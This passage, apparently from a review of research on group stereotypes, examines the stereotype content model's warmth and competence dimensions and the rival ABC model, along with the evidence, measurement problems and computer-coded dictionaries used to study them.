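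A third study used a shorter questionnaire with five samples, ranging from students in Colorado to retirees in Florida and Illinois. Rich people scored 4.34 for competence and 2.48 for warmth, housewives 3.06 and 3.94, and welfare recipients 1.86 and 2.42. The researchers had chosen six groups that were far from the centre of the earlier map and whose ratings varied little. The study therefore supports the claim that well-known stereotypes hold across the United States, but it provides little evidence about how often a group has a clear stereotype.

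Across groups, average ratings of status and competence correlated at 0.97 or 0.98 in all three studies, and those of competition and warmth at between −0.53 and −0.69. When the researchers calculated the correlations separately for each respondent and then averaged them, they were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.88 for status and competence and −0.11 to −0.36 for competition and warmth. In the first student sample, 52 people had competition–warmth correlations centred on −0.46, as the theory predicts, but another 20 had correlations centred on 0.13. Fiske and colleagues suspect that some people had rushed through the 598 ratings. Whatever the reason, averaging by group hides such disagreement, and the map may not match how any one respondent sees the groups.

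Fiske and colleagues acknowledged that a correlation as high as 0.98 might mean the two scales measure the same thing. When they removed the most obvious overlap, between "well educated" on the status scale and "intelligent" on the competence scale, the correlation did not change. Respondents may still have inferred society's view of a group's ability from its jobs and income. That would fit the theory, but a survey cannot show which belief came first. Experiments with invented groups, cited in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008), support the same links and are better evidence that status and competition shape stereotypes.

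### Evidence from other countries

By 2008, researchers had tested the model in 17 countries besides the United States, and Cuddy and colleagues called its two dimensions universal. Federica Durante and colleagues later analysed 36 samples from 25 nations. Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt's *Forecasting the Primary Dimension of Social Perception* (2015) reports that the correlation between status and competence in those samples averaged 0.90 and never fell below 0.74. The link between competition and warmth was much less consistent and was at least marginally significant in only 18 of the 36 samples.

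The pattern varies in how people rate their own groups. Americans put theirs in the warm and competent corner, but 60 students in Hong Kong placed students, Chinese people and Hong Kong locals in the middle. Cuddy and colleagues therefore claim only that people in Western cultures see their own groups as both warm and competent.

*Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2021) has one of the largest single-country samples. Its 1,315 undergraduates, surveyed in 2018, each rated four or five of 41 groups that other students had named. The groups formed the four predicted clusters: warm and competent (such as scientists, soldiers and firefighters), competent but cold (businesspeople and government officials), warm but less competent (farmers and cleaners), and cold and less competent (beggars and drug addicts). A separate sample of 268 students rated the groups'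 status and competition. Status correlated with competence at 0.81, and competition with warmth at −0.77. Because different people gave the two sets of ratings, these correlations cannot be due to respondents keeping their own answers consistent.

Ji and colleagues count 35 of the 41 stereotypes as mixed because the groups' warmth and competence scores differed significantly. This is a weak test because more than a hundred people rated each group, so even small gaps were significant. For example, the stereotype of young people counts as mixed with scores of 3.50 for competence and 3.35 for warmth, and so does the stereotype of drug addicts, with scores of 2.11 and 1.85. A stricter test, which required a group to belong to a cluster that was high on one dimension and low on the other, left 24 mixed stereotypes.

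Another way to measure how mixed a society's stereotypes are is to correlate warmth with competence across all its groups. A correlation near 1 means that people see each group as good on both dimensions or bad on both, while a correlation near 0 allows many mixed stereotypes. Durante and colleagues used this index and found that countries with more unequal incomes had more mixed stereotypes. This fits the idea that such stereotypes help people accept inequality by portraying the poor as kind and the rich as talented. But unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways, and a comparison of 25 nations cannot separate the effects of all these differences.

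In Ji and colleagues' data, the correlation between warmth and competence was 0.585, compared with 0.12 and 0.18 in two earlier Chinese studies. It is close to Denmark's 0.58, though China is much more unequal. Ji and colleagues suggest that the level of conflict in a society may matter, because other research found less mixed stereotypes in both very peaceful and very conflict-ridden countries. The choice of groups could also explain the result. Their list included drug addicts and beggars at one end and soldiers and firefighters at the other, and including such groups raises the correlation. International comparisons of the correlation are therefore reliable only to the extent that the lists of groups are similar.

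### The four facets

The two facets of warmth are sociability (being friendly and likeable) and morality (being honest and trustworthy). The two facets of competence are ability (being skilled and intelligent) and assertiveness (being confident and determined).

Researchers have not always measured the same facets of warmth. The 2002 warmth scales included "sincere", a moral trait, but most later studies of the stereotype content model used only "warm" and "friendly", even though the model still defined warmth as including morality. Colin Leach, Naomi Ellemers and Manuela Barreto argued in 2007 for treating morality separately because it matters most when people evaluate their own groups.

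To test how much the distinction between sociability and morality matters, Kervyn and colleagues had 105 American adults rate 20 groups. The two correlated at 0.88, so a map based on either would look much the same. But a correlation this high still allows exceptions. People may well think of salespeople as friendly but dishonest, and a scale made up of "warm" and "friendly" would miss the dishonesty.

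In the first of the 2002 studies, the competence scale included two words related to assertiveness, "competitive" and "independent". Competence correlated with perceived competition, at 0.33 among students and 0.55 among other adults, although the theory predicts no such link. In the second study, which dropped both words and changed the list of groups, the correlation was −0.16.

### Predicting warmth from threat

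Across SCM studies, the correlation between competition and warmth has averaged only about −0.32. Kervyn and colleagues thought the competition questions were too narrow because they covered only realistic threat, a threat to a group's resources and power. People may also see a group as cold because its values seem to clash with their own, which psychologists call symbolic threat.

In a survey of 20 groups, realistic threat alone accounted for 35% of the variation in sociability. Adding symbolic threat raised this to 60%, and realistic threat no longer made a significant independent contribution. In a follow-up experiment, 85 adults rated 16 groups using either the old competition questions or a new pair, one for each kind of threat. Within individuals' ratings, the new questions predicted warmth better (a coefficient of −0.34, against −0.23 for the old ones). Adding a moral trait to the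 warmth scale made no reliable difference.

The new predictor works better, but it fits somewhat less well with the theory's original claim that stereotypes follow from a group's position in society. A belief that a group has alien values is not a belief about its position, and is arguably part of the stereotype that the theory is supposed to explain. Kervyn and colleagues accept that the new predictor is partly cultural. Ji and colleagues also included a question about incompatible values in their competition scale, which may be one reason their correlation was as strong as −0.77.

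The revision has not worked everywhere. In *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia*, threats to property predicted lower warmth for most ethnic groups, but cultural threat did not improve the prediction.

### An older pair of axes

Long before the SCM, Charles Osgood and colleagues had people rate many kinds of things on scales such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. This technique, the semantic differential, repeatedly produced three dimensions: evaluation, potency and activity. Cuddy and colleagues suggest that the evaluation and potency axes are rotated about 45 degrees from those of warmth and competence. Evaluation would then run from cold and incompetent to warm and competent, and potency from warm and incompetent to cold and competent.

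In simplified form, evaluation is the average of warmth and competence, and potency is competence minus warmth. With the scores from the third of the 2002 studies:

- Rich people: evaluation (2.48 + 4.34) / 2 = 3.41; potency 4.34 − 2.48 = 1.86
- Housewives: evaluation (3.94 + 3.06) / 2 = 3.50; potency 3.06 − 3.94 = −0.88

If respondents rated only how favourably society views each group, the two groups would score almost equally, and the scores would not show that one is stereotyped as powerful and the other as harmless.

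Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt (2013), in *Integrating the stereotype content model (warmth and competence)*, tested whether warmth and competence are a rotation of evaluation and potency, using 73 American adults and 23 groups. Evaluation correlated with warmth at 0.80 and with competence at 0.48. Potency correlated with competence at 0.49 and with warmth at −0.38, although the last correlation was only marginally significant. These results roughly fit a rotation, with evaluation somewhat closer to warmth than an exact 45-degree rotation would place it.

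If both pairs of axes describe the same map, researchers cannot tell from the groups' positions which pair people have in mind. Support for warmth and competence has to come from other evidence, such as how well the two dimensions fit the theory's predictions about status and emotion.

### Do the items measure two separate things?

Averaging six words into a warmth score makes sense only if all six reflect warmth. Fiske and colleagues checked this with exploratory factor analysis, which looks for sets of items that rise and fall together, and kept the words that did so for most groups. The resulting scales were internally consistent, with reliability coefficients between 0.82 and 0.94 in the first two studies. But a scale can also be consistent because some respondents give groups they think society likes higher ratings on every favourable word, whatever the word means. *Extracting the Evaluations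 of Stereotypes* addresses this with a model in which a general evaluation influences ratings on all the competence, morality and sociability items.

Confirmatory factor analysis is a stricter test. The researcher says in advance which items belong to which dimension, works out what correlations should follow, and compares them with the data. Suppose that "friendly" and "sincere" each correlate at 0.8 with underlying warmth, that "capable" does so with underlying competence, and that warmth and competence correlate at 0.5. Then:

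- "friendly" and "sincere" should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- "friendly" and "capable" should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32

If "friendly" and "capable" correlate at 0.55 in the data while the other pairs match the model's predictions, respondents are connecting the two words in some way that the model leaves out.

*Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales* (Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues, 2022) applies such tests to other researchers' published data. A 2021 preprint, *Examining the Structural Validity of English Stereotype Content Measures*, covers 78 datasets from 43 studies with English-speaking participants. Only 34.81% of 586 models had an adequate structure, meaning that the scales clearly measured warmth and competence in those cases. Schemmerling, Friehs and colleagues (2022), who include Gandalf Nicolas, a developer of the stereotype dictionaries, summarise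 the evidence as showing that both English and German scales perform poorly.

Part of the trouble may be that the scales keep changing. The 2002 paper alone used four words for warmth in its first study, six in its second and two in its third. Friehs's doctoral thesis, *On the structural validity, measurement and advanced statistical modelling of the stereotype content model*, criticises both how the scales were first developed and the later habit of varying them without checking their properties.

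Warmth and competence may still be real dimensions even if the model fails, because one awkward item or two near-synonyms, such as "warm" and "friendly", can make it fit poorly. The tests also typically examine how respondents differ in their ratings of one group, whereas an SCM map depends on how average ratings differ between groups. A scale could measure the difference between two respondents' views of nurses poorly and still separate nurses from bankers. Poor fit is therefore most damaging for studies that use the scales to compare individuals.

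### Do they mean the same for every group?

Comparing groups on a map requires measurement invariance, which means the items relate to the underlying dimension in the same way for each group. Invariance can fail even if the items form two clear factors.

Suppose people think lawyers and nurses are equally competent and rate both 4 for "capable" and 4 for "skillful". But they rate lawyers 5 for "confident" and nurses 3, because lawyers have a reputation for self-assurance. Averaging the three ratings gives lawyers a higher competence score than nurses, 4.33 to 3.67, entirely because of the word "confident".

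Researchers have to establish three things in turn before they can safely make such comparisons. The same items must belong to the same dimensions for each group, each item must be tied to its dimension equally closely across groups, and groups that are equal on a dimension must receive equal ratings on its items. The example fails the last condition, which is needed to compare averages.

SCM research shows signs of this problem. Respondents rated housewives low in competence in some samples and high in others, and Kervyn and colleagues suggested in 2015 that respondents may think of different kinds of competence when rating traditional women and professionals. They also cited evidence that competence ratings of subgroups of Black people depend on whether researchers ask about ability or intelligence.

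In the third 2002 study, housewives scored almost one and a half points higher than rich people for warmth on a five-point scale. The quirks of one or two words are unlikely to explain all of that difference, but a gap of 0.15, like some in the Chinese study, could easily come from a single item.

### Society's view or one's own

In experiments with 301, 126 and 1,221 participants, Kotzur and colleagues found harsher ratings under the "society" wording. These ratings would push a group such as elderly people further into the mixed corner of the map, making mixed stereotypes look more pronounced than they are in people's own opinions.

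The invariance problem also affected the experiments. Kotzur and colleagues had to give up many of the comparisons between conditions because the scales did not meet the requirements for them. Comparing only the averages would have hidden this, since one average can be subtracted from another whether or not they measure the same thing.

To check whether respondents reported society's view rather than their own, Fiske and colleagues compared the ratings given by white women, white men and members of ethnic minorities, assuming that personal opinions would differ between these groups. Only 8% of 280 comparisons showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This supports the claim that respondents reported society's view but doesn't settle it. The minority samples were too small to divide by gender, so the comparisons could have missed real differences, and people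 who share the same personal stereotypes would also give similar answers.

The questionnaire mixed the two perspectives, since its competition items referred to "people like me". Fiske and colleagues said in hindsight they might have worded those items differently. Kervyn and colleagues' 2015 version asks whether giving resources to a group takes them away from "the rest of society", but Ji and colleagues kept "people like me".

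Fiske's 2018 article *Stereotype Content* defends the SCM's measures, describing the two dimensions as "measured reliably and validly" and citing agreement between surveys, laboratory experiments and studies of different cultures. The article appeared before the large re-analysis, so it doesn't address those findings. Agreement between methods is good evidence that warmth and competence matter in how people see groups, but it cannot show that a particular set of words measures them equally well for housewives and lawyers.

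### Why two scales cannot show that there are only two dimensions

Respondents who rate groups only on warmth and competence can describe them only in those terms. Almost any two scales that are not too closely related would also spread the groups across a graph. If researchers had asked how religious and how healthy each group was, they would have found clusters on those scales too.

Supporters of the model can cite a study, described by Cuddy and colleagues, in which two factors accounted for almost 90% of the variation in ratings of 300 trait words. But the researchers had picked many of the words to represent existing versions of the two dimensions, and participants rated them on scales for those same ideas. The result is therefore good evidence that labels such as "communion" and "warmth" overlap, but weaker evidence about what else people believe about groups.

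A 1968 study by Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues avoids part of this problem. They asked people to sort 69 common personality traits by which ones occur together in the same person, without telling them what to base their choices on. The resulting two-dimensional map fitted ratings of how socially and intellectually good each trait was, two qualities that resemble warmth and competence. However, the study concerned the traits of individuals, and traits leave out much of what people associate with groups, such as their jobs, beliefs and living conditions.

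Fiske and colleagues said in 2002 that warmth and competence might not be the only dimensions, and suggested activity as another. The 2013 comparison with Osgood's axes gives this some support, since warmth and competence together accounted for only 4% of the variation in how active the groups seemed.

In their second study, Ji and colleagues found another kind of stereotype that a map of warmth and competence can leave out. They asked 48 students to describe 24 of the groups in their own words, and 52 others to rate how typical the common answers were on a scale from 1 to 7. For firefighters, "dangerous work" scored 6.33. This answer doesn't describe how kind or able firefighters are, and none of the rating scales in the first study could have recorded it.

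## Sorting groups by similarity

Ji and colleagues' students could mention firefighters' dangerous work because nobody had given them a list of traits. Researchers can also avoid supplying traits by asking only which groups are alike. Someone who says that bankers are more like doctors than like nurses must have some similarity in mind, which researchers can try to identify. Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) used this method in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups* to find out whether people use warmth and competence when they are free to compare groups on any basis.

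They also doubted that the SCM's lists of groups were neutral, because its instructions had mentioned ethnicity, race, gender, occupation and ability as examples, which may have influenced the groups people named. Koch's doctoral thesis, *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology* (2016), reports the same studies and compares this to asking how people tell cars apart using only cars of the same price and size. Colour will seem to matter most because little else varies.

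### From distances to a map

In the first study, 213 Americans each named 40 social groups. The researchers kept the 80 groups that more than 10% of participants had named, including white people, Democrats, atheists and gamers. Eighty groups make 3,160 pairs, so 843 other people each rated how dissimilar the two groups were in 80 randomly chosen pairs.

Most of the later studies used a quicker method, the spatial arrangement task. Participants dragged the names of groups on a screen, placing groups closer together the more similar they seemed. Moving one name changes its distance from all the others, so one person can compare dozens of groups in a few minutes. The researchers then averaged the distance between each pair across participants.

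Multidimensional scaling turns the average distances into a map. Suppose participants place rich people and homeless people 8 cm apart, hippies and Christians 6 cm apart, and every other pair 5 cm apart. The four groups cannot all lie on one line, because no point on a line is 5 cm from two points that are 8 cm apart. They fit exactly on a flat sheet if hippies and Christians sit on opposite sides of the line between rich and homeless people, each 3 cm from its midpoint. Each is then 5 cm from both rich and homeless people, since 3² + 4² = 5².

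To label the map's axes, researchers compare it with other people's ratings of the groups. These ratings, from 0 to 100, are invented:

| Group | Position (cm from centre) | Agency | Progressive beliefs | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich people | 4 up | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Homeless people | 4 down | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Hippies | 3 right | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| Christians | 3 left | 50 | 20 | 60 |

For each scale, a computer finds the direction across the map in which the ratings rise most steadily. Agency rises by 10 points for every centimetre up the map, and progressive beliefs rise by 10 points for every centimetre to the right, so both fit perfectly, with a correlation of 1. Warmth is higher for the two groups nearer the centre and does not rise steadily in any direction, so its best correlation is 0.

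With 80 groups, no flat map can match every distance, so the computer finds the closest fit it can. Adding a third or fourth dimension always improves the fit but makes the map harder to interpret.

### Agency, beliefs and the warm centre

Koch and colleagues ran seven studies with 4,451 participants. To interpret the first map, they had 620 people rate the 80 groups, each person using one of 24 scales. Sixteen of the scales fell into three sets. Agency covered power, status, wealth, dominance, confidence and competitiveness. Beliefs ran from traditional, religious and conservative to modern, science-oriented and liberal. Communion, which corresponds roughly to the SCM's warmth, covered traits such as trustworthy, sincere and likable.

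The table shows how well each set fitted five of the two-dimensional maps. The last column gives the correlation between a group's warmth and its closeness to the centre.

| Groups and task | Agency | Beliefs | Warmth | Warmth and closeness to centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 American groups, rated in pairs | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| The same 80 groups, arranged on a screen | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
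| 76 German groups, arranged on a screen | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 42 American groups, named with less prompting | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 61 American groups that are common in books | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

Agency and beliefs fitted every map well, and much better than warmth did. People tended to rate groups with average agency and beliefs as warm, and groups that were extreme in either as cold. Koch and colleagues' conclusion, known as the ABC model, is that people tell groups apart by agency and beliefs, and that warmth emerges from a group's position on those two dimensions.

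Koch links the warm centre to the more general idea that there are fewer ways to be good than to be bad. A meal can be too hot or too cold, but only a narrow range in between is right. If the same is true of groups, both too much and too little power could make a group seem unpleasant.

The layout of the screen could have produced some of these results. People associate power with height, and participants tended to put powerful groups near the top (a correlation of 0.74 in the first American arrangement study). But the pair ratings produced the same two axes without any screen layout. In another study, 66 people chose their own two characteristics before arranging the groups, and had to put the one they considered more important on the horizontal axis. Agency and beliefs again fitted best.

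The names that those 66 people gave their characteristics support the model less strongly. When other participants sorted the names into categories, they assigned an average of 28% to agency, 31% to beliefs and 21% to warmth. Warmth came third, but much closer to the other two than the map suggested.

The instructions might also have steered people towards naming groups defined by beliefs, because they mentioned that some groups are based on how people "see the world". Koch and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with a neutral question, and 40 of the 42 groups on the new list were also on the old one. The researchers also made a list of the groups that appeared most often in American books, headed by children, women and old people, and found the same two axes.

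The comparison with the SCM is somewhat inexact because the scales for "competent", "smart", "skillful" and "friendly" were among the eight that the researchers dropped for not belonging clearly to one set. The scales that remained under "agency" are close to what the SCM calls status, which in that theory is a cause of perceived competence. The two models therefore differ less on agency than on whether beliefs or warmth should accompany it.

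### How averaging hid warmth

In the lecture slides *Measuring Subtle Bias*, Fiske acknowledges the challenge that the SCM's dimensions came from theory and that people did not produce them spontaneously. Supporters of the two models then worked together to find out why their results differed. Their paper, *Groups' warmth is a personal matter* (Koch, Imhoff and colleagues, 2020), proposes that people do sort groups by warmth but disagree about which groups are warm.

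Suppose Ana is conservative, Ben is progressive, and each thinks that people with similar beliefs to their own are warm. Both place four groups along a line purely by how warm they think each group is, from 0 to 10:

| Group | Ana's warmth rating | Ben's warmth rating | Average warmth | Progressive beliefs (both agree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Republicans | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
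| Hippies | 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Atheists | 1 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Ana and Ben both put Christians 8 points from atheists and 1 point from Republicans. Their lines are mirror images, so the distances match and the average map keeps its shape. But average warmth is 5 for every group, so it cannot explain the map, while beliefs explain it perfectly. A researcher would wrongly conclude that Ana and Ben sorted the groups by beliefs, when both sorted them by warmth.

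The researchers tested whether people really disagree more about warmth by asking participants in the United States, Germany, South Africa and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu to rate groups in their own societies. Everyone rated each group twice, so the researchers could separate stable personal opinions from inconsistent answers. Differences between groups that raters agreed on accounted for 45% of the variation in agency ratings and 37% in beliefs, but only 12% in warmth. Personal disagreements about particular groups accounted for 32% of the variation in agency, 36% in beliefs and 48% in warmth. Inconsistent answers therefore do not fully explain the low agreement about warmth.

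The results also cast some doubt on how widely the beliefs dimension applies. In Tamil Nadu, where most of the groups were castes and communities, shared differences made up only 13% of the variation in beliefs, not reliably more than the 6% for warmth. Americans' agreement about beliefs is unsurprising, because many of the American groups, such as Democrats and atheists, are defined by their beliefs.

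In a sample of 291 Americans, participants disagreed about how warm groups were, and they tended to give higher warmth ratings to groups they saw as similar to themselves, especially in beliefs. The model's estimate of warmth rose from 3.18 out of 10 for groups at the opposite end of the beliefs scale from the rater to 5.72 for groups at the same point.

A follow-up with 961 people was designed to test cause and effect. Some participants named groups they did not belong to, ranging from "downright traditional" to "downright modern", and then rated the groups' warmth. Others named groups they considered trustworthy or untrustworthy and then rated the groups' beliefs or agency. Similarity in beliefs predicted warmth more strongly than the reverse, but for agency the difference between the two directions was not reliable. This is suggestive evidence of cause and effect, but participants chose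 the groups themselves, and a very traditional group may differ from a very modern one in many other ways.

The decisive test was to analyse the same data in two ways. In one study, 199 Americans arranged 30 groups and then rated those groups themselves. The researchers either averaged everyone's answers before looking for axes, as in 2016, or compared each person's map with that person's own ratings and averaged the results:

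| | Averaging people first | Analysing each person first |
|---|---|---|
| Agency as an axis | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Beliefs as an axis | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Warmth as an axis | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Warmth as closeness to the centre | 0.79 | 0.14 |

All the numbers are lower in the second column, probably because one person's answers are noisier than an average. But warmth now fits almost as well as the other two dimensions, and the warm centre has nearly disappeared. This makes sense if people find groups similar to themselves warm. Groups in the middle are not very far from anyone, so they are rated fairly warm on average even if few individuals consider them the warmest.

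The individual results do not show exactly which dimension each person used. Ben's warmth ratings match his beliefs ratings, so both would fit his map equally well whichever he had in mind. A second study partly addresses this problem. Its 190 participants named the two dimensions they had used, and warmth fitted better for those who named it.

The averaging problem also affects the last of the 2016 studies, in which 214 people sorted groups by whether their members would like each other or would be in the same place at the same time. Similarity in agency and beliefs predicted both judgements far better than similarity in warmth did. But the researchers calculated similarity in warmth from average ratings, which would miss each person's own idea of which groups are warm.

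### What the two sides settled

In the 2020 paper, the ABC model's supporters accepted that people spontaneously use warmth, and the SCM's supporters accepted that people spontaneously use beliefs, at least when judging similarity. In *Navigating the Social World* (2021), Abele, Ellemers and colleagues tried to reconcile five theories, including these two. The other three mainly concern how people judge themselves, other individuals, or one or two groups.

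They proposed common names for dimensions that had different labels across the theories: "vertical" for competence, which is about getting ahead, and "horizontal" for warmth, which is about getting along. Each dimension keeps its two facets.

Supporters of four of the theories endorsed this scheme, but supporters of the ABC model did not fully agree. They still wanted the vertical dimension to include status and power, and wanted beliefs to be a third dimension. They said they would accept two general dimensions only if these consistently took precedence over socioeconomic success and beliefs in further experiments. A preprint, *Dimensions of stereotypes about groups*, combines the competing lists into six dimensions: the four facets, status and beliefs.

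The theories had also differed on which dimension comes first, partly because "first" had different meanings. It can mean faster, and in experiments on rapid word recognition, people recognise and evaluate words about warmth faster than words about competence. It can also mean more important, and people forming an impression of a stranger or an unfamiliar group usually look for information about warmth and give it more weight. When people judge themselves, however, competence often matters more for self-esteem.

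Abele and colleagues call the remaining sense pragmatic diagnosticity, meaning how stable, visible and widely agreed the differences between groups are. Competence and status are more diagnostic in this sense. For example, people can agree more easily on whether surgeons or cleaners have more prestige than on which of them are kinder. Someone could therefore notice hostility first, care most about honesty, and still find it easiest to sort forty groups by wealth.

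The number of groups may matter too. ABC studies typically use at least 40 groups, SCM studies about a dozen, and the other theories' studies only one or two. Abele and colleagues suggest that people judging a few groups think about possible encounters, which makes warmth relevant, while those judging many take a more detached view. In earlier research, people learning about a group new to their neighbourhood asked mainly about warmth, while those analysing groups in their country asked more about status and beliefs. However, that research varied people's goals, and the 2021 paper left the effect of the number of groups for future experiments.

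### What a similarity map can miss

Researchers can name an axis only if they have a matching scale, so some axes may go unnamed. In the first American arrangement study, adding a third dimension to the map increased the variation in distances it captured from 78% to 85%, but none of the three sets of scales adequately explained that dimension. The 2020 collaboration acknowledged that it might have missed youthfulness, attractiveness or foreignness because it had no ratings for them.

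In 2016, Koch and colleagues tried to check for missing dimensions. They drew nine lines through the centre of a map at different angles, ranked the groups along each line, and asked people to guess the characteristic behind each ranking. Other people then sorted the guesses into agency, beliefs, warmth or "no match". For every line, agency or beliefs received the most choices, and "no match" never received more than about 20%.

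This is useful evidence that the researchers had not overlooked an obvious axis, but it has weaknesses. Between 22% and 38% of the answers, depending on the map, were "I don't know". The agency category was also broad enough to include "confident", "wealthy" and "dominating", so a guess could count as agency without being about social class. Finally, the check could not recover anything that the researchers had lost by reducing the distances to two dimensions.

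The map also depends on which groups are sorted. An earlier sorting study by Pattyn, Rosseel and Van Hiel found five or six dimensions, including age and gender. Koch attributes this to the researchers' choice of groups, which included punks, senior citizens and "typical woman".

Even if a map matched every distance, it would not show how much of what people think about groups it covered. The 78% refers to differences in the distances between groups, not to the share of people's thoughts about them. A belief about only one group, such as that firefighters do dangerous work, might barely affect the map, and a belief that applied equally to every group would not affect it at all. A strong axis also need not be a common topic. In Fiske's early counts of free descriptions, people mentioned groups' beliefs much less often than their warmth.

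## Free descriptions coded by computer

Researchers have to sort thousands of different words into categories before they can count how often people mention each topic in free descriptions. Human judges are slow, and judges in different laboratories may sort the same words differently. In 2021 Nicolas and colleagues published dictionaries that let a computer do the sorting. In 2022 they used the dictionaries to develop the spontaneous stereotype content model (SSCM), a taxonomy of about 14 kinds of content in people's descriptions of groups.

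### Building the dictionaries

The team took its starting words, or seeds, from published lists for measuring sociability, morality, ability, assertiveness, status, and political and religious beliefs. They added any missing opposites, so that both "friendly" and "unfriendly" would count as sociability content, and labelled each word as high or low on its dimension. Many words have several meanings, so the team picked out the relevant meanings and kept the 455 that two of the researchers agreed on.

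They then expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of English that records each meaning of a word separately and links it to related meanings, such as synonyms and antonyms. A computer can start from the psychological meaning of "warm" and follow the links to other words about friendliness without collecting words about temperature. The researchers looked for further topics in the answers that still matched none of the lists, and expanded those in the same way. The final version had 14,449 words in 28 dictionaries, including some for health, clothing and relatives, which the original theories did not cover. Later studies merged the dictionaries into broader dimensions.

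The team tested coverage, the share of answers that a coding scheme can classify, by having 201 Americans each write ten words about five of 20 groups. Expanding the scheme raised coverage from 20.2% to 77%. In a new sample describing the same groups, coverage was 84%.

The researchers also had to check whether the words were in the right dictionaries, because high coverage alone does not make a coding scheme good. A list of every word in English would cover almost everything but reveal nothing about stereotypes.

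### Checking the dictionaries

Words in the same dictionary should be more similar in meaning than words in different dictionaries. Using word embeddings, the researchers found an average cosine similarity of 0.177 within dictionaries and 0.097 between them.

They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of how well the items on a scale hang together, and found values above 0.9 for most dictionaries. This is less impressive than it sounds, because alpha rises with the number of items. For k items with an average correlation of r, alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For a dictionary of 1,000 words:

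- with the average similarity found within dictionaries: (1,000 × 0.177) / (1 + 999 × 0.177) ≈ 0.995
- with the average similarity found between dictionaries: (1,000 × 0.097) / (1 + 999 × 0.097) ≈ 0.991

A long list of words from many dictionaries would therefore also score above 0.9. The gap between 0.177 and 0.097 is better evidence that the dictionaries are coherent.

Comparisons with older dictionaries gave mixed support. The warmth dictionary had a similarity of 0.57 to an existing list for communion, a concept closely related to warmth, and only 0.12 to a list of number words. But its similarity to an older list of religious words was 0.56, so this test barely separates warmth from religion.

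In another test, 245 people saw six random words from a dictionary and rated from 1 to 6 how well they fitted each of twelve themes. For every dictionary, the intended theme scored highest, but the margins varied widely. Words from the geography dictionary scored 4.25 for geography and at most 2.76 for any other theme. Words from the morality dictionary scored 3.42 for morality, slightly below the midpoint of the scale, and 3.11 for sociability. Words from the sociability and assertiveness dictionaries fitted emotion almost as well as their own themes.

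The researchers also had 251 people describe groups in seven words each and then rate them. Respondents who chose words higher in warmth tended to give higher warmth ratings (a coefficient of 0.36), and the same was true of competence (0.30).

Finally, Nicolas and colleagues applied the dictionaries to 500 obituaries and compared the results with two readers' ratings of the people described. The correlations ranged from 0.24 for status to 0.39 for ability, except for beliefs, where the correlation was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. Disagreement between the readers limits how closely any score can match their ratings, and they agreed particularly poorly about assertiveness. But they agreed best about beliefs, so disagreement cannot explain the low correlation for beliefs. Nicolas and colleagues suggest that the obituaries contained too few words about them.

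Word counting is especially error-prone on full sentences, because a program that matches single words will count "not friendly" as friendly and miss sarcasm. One-word answers mostly avoid this problem, but they can still be ambiguous. For example, the morality dictionary includes "setup" because it can mean framing someone for a crime, although people more often use it to mean an arrangement of equipment.

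### Finding clusters in the answers

For the first SSCM study, Nicolas and colleagues recruited 400 Americans online. Each participant saw six of the 43 groups and listed six characteristics of each, using one or two words per characteristic. The researchers asked participants to write anything that came to mind, whether or not they believed it was accurate. The answers may therefore mix personal and cultural stereotypes.

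The researchers first looked for patterns without using the dictionaries. They took the words that respondents had given at least five times, represented each with an embedding, and applied k-means clustering, which divides items into a chosen number of clusters. The procedure repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre, then moves each centre to the average position of its items.

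Suppose five words lie at positions 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 on a line, and the computer starts with two centres at 1 and 2. Only the word at 1 is closer to the first centre, so the other four go to the second, which moves to their average, 7.25. The word at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches. The centres move to 1.5 and 9, no more words switch, and the procedure stops. With real embeddings, the computer follows the same steps, but each word's position consists of hundreds of numbers instead of one.

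Several statistical criteria indicated 40 clusters. Two researchers named the clusters, using one or two labels for each. Eight clusters related to morality, seven to sociability, six to assertiveness and five to ability. Others related to health, appearance, emotion and deviance, which here means how unusual a group seems.

The researchers could not label two of the clusters. One of them contained "break", "open" and "broke", which are related as physical descriptions but not as descriptions of people. Embeddings can conflate different meanings of a word in this way. The clusters covered only about 74% of the answers, because the researchers had left out rare words.

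### Scoring answers with the dictionaries

The dictionaries covered 86.4% of the answers, including many of the rare words. The computer gives each answer up to three scores: prevalence (whether the word belongs to a dimension at all), direction and valence. Valence comes from separate lists of positive and negative words and runs from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). These are the full scores for the earlier example of "friendly", "religious" and "liberal":

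| Answer | Dimension | Prevalence | Direction | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Sociability | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Religious | Beliefs | 1 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Liberal | Beliefs | 1 | −1 | 0.10 |

To score the whole description, the researchers add up prevalence and average the other two:

- Sociability has a prevalence of 1, a direction of 1 and a valence of 0.73.
- Beliefs has a prevalence of 2, a direction of 0 and a valence of (−0.03 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.035.

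Direction and valence usually go together. Friendliness, for example, is both high in sociability and pleasant. The two correlated at more than 0.73 for sociability, morality, ability and status, but only at 0.41 for assertiveness, and they were unrelated for beliefs. The correlation was lower for assertiveness because words high in assertiveness can be positive, like "confident", or negative, like "aggressive".

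### What people mention

The table shows the estimated share of all answers that concerned each dimension, and the average valence of those answers:

| Dimension | Share of answers (%) | Valence | Common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 18.5 | −0.09 | Greedy, honest |
| Sociability | 16.2 | −0.01 | Friendly, mean |
| Ability | 15.7 | 0.14 | Smart, uninformed |
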